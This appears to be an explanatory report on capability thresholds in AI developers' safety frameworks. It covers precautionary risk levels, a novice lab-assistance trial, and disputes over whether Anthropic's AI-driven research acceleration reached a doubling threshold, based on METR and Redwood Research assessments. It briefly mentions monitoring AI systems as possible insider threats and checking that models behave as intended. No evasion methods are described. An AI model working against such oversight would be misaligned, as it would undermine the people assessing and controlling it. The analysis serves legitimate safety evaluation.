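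What a precautionary designation means in practice depends partly on how good the tests are. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and the model then scores below the cut-off on a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the test detects 90% of models that have the capability, the probability falls to 2.6%. If it detects only half of them, the probability falls to 11.6%. The level then depends on both the test and the rule:

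| Assign the higher level if the probability is | After the better test (2.6%) | After the weaker test (11.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| above 50% | lower | lower |
| above 10% | lower | higher |
| above 1% | higher | higher |

Under the 50% rule, a developer with poor tests gets the lower level. Under the 10% rule it gets the higher one, so it has a reason to improve its tests. Under the 1% rule, the model gets the higher level even with the better test. "Cannot rule out" could mean either of the last two rules, since the phrase doesn't specify how small the remaining probability must be. OpenAI gave no such figure in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

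A precautionary High is also less informative than a confirmed one. If two models are both at High, one may have the capability, while for the other the developer's tests can no longer rule it out. Readers then can't tell from the level alone whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one. Publishing the reason along with the level, as OpenAI did for Agent, avoids this confusion.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

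OpenAI's o1-preview came close to human experts on ProtocolQA, but a model that scores well on a written test does not necessarily help people in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in February 2026, tested whether AI models help novices with practical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together imitate the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet.

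Almost no one completed the core sequence of tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed it, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Someone extrapolating from the written tests would probably have expected the AI group to do clearly better.

The trial was too small to rule out that the models helped. With so few successes, a rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 6, which would nearly double the success rate. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though this difference was not statistically significant either.

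The result therefore weakens the case for inferring from benchmark scores that models help novices, but it does not show that they give no help. It also does not prove that OpenAI's caution about Agent that summer was a mistake, because a precautionary designation requires only a serious possibility of real help. The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and later ones may help novices more. Such trials take months, so by the time the results appear, developers are usually assigning levels to newer models.

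### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development (R&D) contains a number, but experts still disagree about whether the company has reached it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes the two ways of meeting it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, which has three conditions:

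- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would make in two years at the baseline rate.
- It is plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

For the baseline, Anthropic considers both the pace of progress it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen over an extended period without such help.

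Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. Its evidence included a survey of staff about how they used the model. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and outsiders saw only a summary of the survey.

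In its May review, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had a small sample, coarse answer options and a framing that could influence the answers, and METR's earlier research had shown that people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6.

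In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. The published wording was true, but readers could not tell from it how close the figure was to 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Zinner notes that METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

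In September, Anthropic reported in the system card (the testing and safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained doubling. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

### METR's November assessment

METR spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining data inside Anthropic, and published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on it at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged from all the evidence it saw that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024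 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The interval contains the threshold of 2, so the estimate doesn't establish whether the true factor reaches it. If the errors are roughly symmetrical on a ratio scale and no value was more likely than another beforehand, there is about a 40% chance that the true factor is at least 2. That is less than an even chance but well above 10%, which is enough to justify the higher level if missing a real crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Two people could therefore accept METR's estimate in full and still disagree about the level because they weigh the two errors differently.

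According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that her reading of the assessment and of Anthropic's policy suggested the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic reached the same conclusion within days. In its original share prospectus, dated 26 October, it had designated no current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November that it had determined that it had met it. Anthropic based this determination on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

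A day before that last filing, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's research as a whole. A framework that assigns levels only to models could not include a finding about a company's research as a whole.

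The consequences of the new level are also unclear. Anthropic's plans for this stage include recording critical AI-development work, using AI to look for insider threats from both people and AI systems, and systematically checking whether its models behave as intended. In the filing, the company says only that it is "evaluating the implications".

### Disputes over the definition

Anthropic's policy explicitly distinguishes a doubling in researchers' productivity from a doubling in the pace of progress, though the two are easily confused. Training a better model also takes compute, which doesn't increase just because researchers work faster. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that staff put their productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview at about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that it was unclear what the staff were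 estimating.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, uses a simple model to convert one quantity into the other. If AI makes every employee *L* times as fast and compute for experiments stays the same, research speeds up by *L*^*a*, where *a* is the weight on labour. About two thirds of AI progress comes from research and one third from larger training runs, so

pace of progress = 2/3 × *L*^*a* + 1/3

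Redwood's best guess for *a* is 0.55, but it considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The result depends heavily on this choice:

| Weight on labour | Pace of progress if staff are 4 times as fast | Staff speed-up needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

Anthropic had observed a fourfold speed-up among its staff, and thought that doubling the pace would take about ten times that, or roughly 40 times. Redwood's best guess is that it would take a speed-up of 5.3 times, so the two organisations could agree about how much faster staff had become and still disagree about how close the threshold was. Redwood also doubted the fourfold figure, and put the true speed-up at about 1.55 times.

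The multiple also depends on the baseline. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If a normal pace would have been 20% faster, the factor of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. It also matters how much of the doubling AI must produce. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Eighty per cent of the additional 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would bring the pace to 1.72 times the baseline, which is less than a doubling. Anthropic's wording requires only that AI account for a substantial part, and 80% clearly satisfies that.

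The word "expect" probably matters most. Benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend may discover an acceleration too late to prepare. In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had once recognized an acceleration only after it occurred. Including expectations in the threshold corrects this delay, but it replaces checkable measurements with forecasts that nobody can verify yet.

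### Disputes over the data

Even when analysts agree on a definition, the factor depends on which models they include. Anthropic reported a factor of 1.7 in its card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it added new models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider who had access only to public models would have placed the company further below the threshold.

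An analyst also has to decide whether a sudden rise is part of a trend. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez describes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that the first Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. When Ord separates the jump from the trend, he finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast.

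For example, by Anthropic's own figures, its models had been gaining about 13.6 index points a year, and Mythos Preview appeared 5.8 points above that trend. At 1.9 times the old rate, they would gain 25.8 points in a year. If 5.8 of those were a one-off jump, the other 20 would be about 1.5 times the old yearly gain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, dprkay (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fit the data well. The exercise was informal, but its result is similar.

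| Estimate | Pace relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Ord, with Mythos as a one-off jump | about 1.4 |
| Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| dprkay, a jump and a steeper slope | 1.63 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, including unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's private August figures, as METR calculated | 1.97 |

None of the central estimates reaches 2, and they differ mostly because of choices that Anthropic's definition doesn't settle. METR did try different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and almost every version gave a factor of about two. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the index was only the part Anthropic had left in the public report. He may be right, but readers can't assess the other evidence because the public report doesn't include it.

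The index also covers only tasks that are easy to grade, so it could overstate the acceleration if messier work has sped up less. Rodriguez notes that it could also miss progress, since AI's mathematics scores have not risen much faster even though models are now solving famous open problems. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR thinks the company may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did.

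Staff estimates are much larger than any of these factors. The Indian Express reported that, in informal Slack polls, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, about double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the twelvefold speed-up were real, progress would be about three times as fast, using Redwood's best guess for the weight on labour. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

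More careful surveys produce smaller numbers. In a separate survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The difference may arise because respondents finished many tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even the lower figures.

Records of work avoid the problem of self-report, but interpreting them also requires assumptions. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculates that, if each line is as useful as before, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR, where Kwa works, disagree. If AI writes longer programs for the same purpose, the factor of eight overstates the increase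 in useful output.

### Disputes over the cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Other explanations, such as hiring, new data or a research breakthrough, may account for its start. The change began in October 2025, about when Claude could first write code by itself for hours, which suggests that AI then became more important. But one change in trend at one company is not enough to separate AI's effect from the effects of everything else that happened there that autumn.

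In its August report, Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had come mainly from factors other than AI, but it considered its models a key reason the faster trend continued. METR's 80% estimate is for the acceleration in October 2026. AI's share could have grown over the year, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

Anthropic also measures automation by the share of its AI R&D work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. A company could automate a quarter of its work and speed up very little if that work was not what limited progress. Staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work.

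### What redaction hides

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The table lists some of what the public has and lacks:

| Question | What outsiders can see | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is progress? | The index and METR's estimate | The other evidence that made METR more confident |
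| How much is due to AI? | The figure of 80%, the timing and some interviews | Most of the reasoning behind 80% |
| Will something slow it down? | METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months | The analysis of compute, data and algorithms |
| Has Anthropic met its threshold? | The determination of 10 November | The forecasts for future models |

METR writes that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty. The hidden evidence also makes it harder to compare companies. Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks exaggerate progress on real work, but largely left Anthropic out because it had not released similarly detailed data.

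Anthropic has substantive reasons for the redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. He argued that describing exactly what drives the acceleration would harm Anthropic commercially and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That argument is strongest for training methods and weaker for a bare forecast of an index score. Such a forecast reveals little about how to achieve the score, although a rival might still learn something from knowing what is possible.

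### Making expert judgements more reliable

Fixing the criteria in advance limits what people can argue about later. Anthropic's published definition did this in part, since everyone in the dispute accepted the factor of two. A fuller rule would also have named the index, the baseline dates, the treatment of unreleased models and sudden jumps, and the probability at which the company would act. Most of the estimates between 1.4 and 1.97 would then not have been competing answers to the same question.

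A fixed formula could replace some of the judgement. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) found formulas about 10% more accurate than human judgement on average across 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology. Researchers could test those formulas on past cases with known outcomes. There are hardly any such cases for severe AI risks, so nobody knows whether a formula would be more accurate than a panel of experts, or how accurate either would be.

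Comparing independent ratings shows how much a judgement depends on who makes it. Suppose five experts privately put the probability that a model has a dangerous capability at 2%, 4%, 6%, 12% and 36%. If the threshold for the higher level is 10%, their average of 12% places the model in the higher level, while their median of 6% places it in the lower one. If they discuss the case first and the most senior person thinks 4%, the other four may move towards that figure, and the record will not show that they disagreed. Collecting estimates before the discussion keeps a record of the disagreement, but the panel still needs a rule for combining them.

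Expert panels can disagree widely even when they share criteria. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave 166 submitted papers to two separate committees. Both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed about the other 43, and each rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. They agreed on 74% of papers, but would have agreed on 61% if each had accepted the same number of papers at random. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.74 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or about 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

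Choosing the best quarter of a set of papers is a different task from judging one model, so the figure does not apply to capability levels. No developer seems to have published the equivalent experiment, in which two panels independently assign a level from the same evidence. It would cost much less than a laboratory trial, and the panels could use confidential evidence if both worked inside the company. Until someone runs it, the classification consistency of expert judgement on AI capability levels is unknown.

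Separating the people who build a model from those who assess it can reduce motivated reasoning, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends doing so and making clear who is responsible for the final decision. Outside review increases that separation, and METR's reviewers found the miscounted survey answer and the factor of 1.97, both of which a reader of Anthropic's public reports would have missed. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it model access and free usage.

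Outside review has expanded quickly. In a 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR judged the redactions justified on balance. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning, then approved which non-public facts it could disclose. The November assessment examined one company, Anthropic, in more depth, but METR still relied on what Anthropic chose to provide, and Anthropic refused a few of its requests for data. No second outside team has examined the same material, so we can't tell how much the conclusions depend on METR's particular researchers.

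Forecasts are also difficult to rely on because well-informed people can be badly wrong about the pace of AI progress. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and described himself as seriously wrong after METR's assessment. Anthropic could lodge its forecasts for future models with an outside body now and publish them once those models are no longer commercially sensitive. Reviewers could then score the forecasts against what happened, which would provide a track record for the next determination based on expectation.
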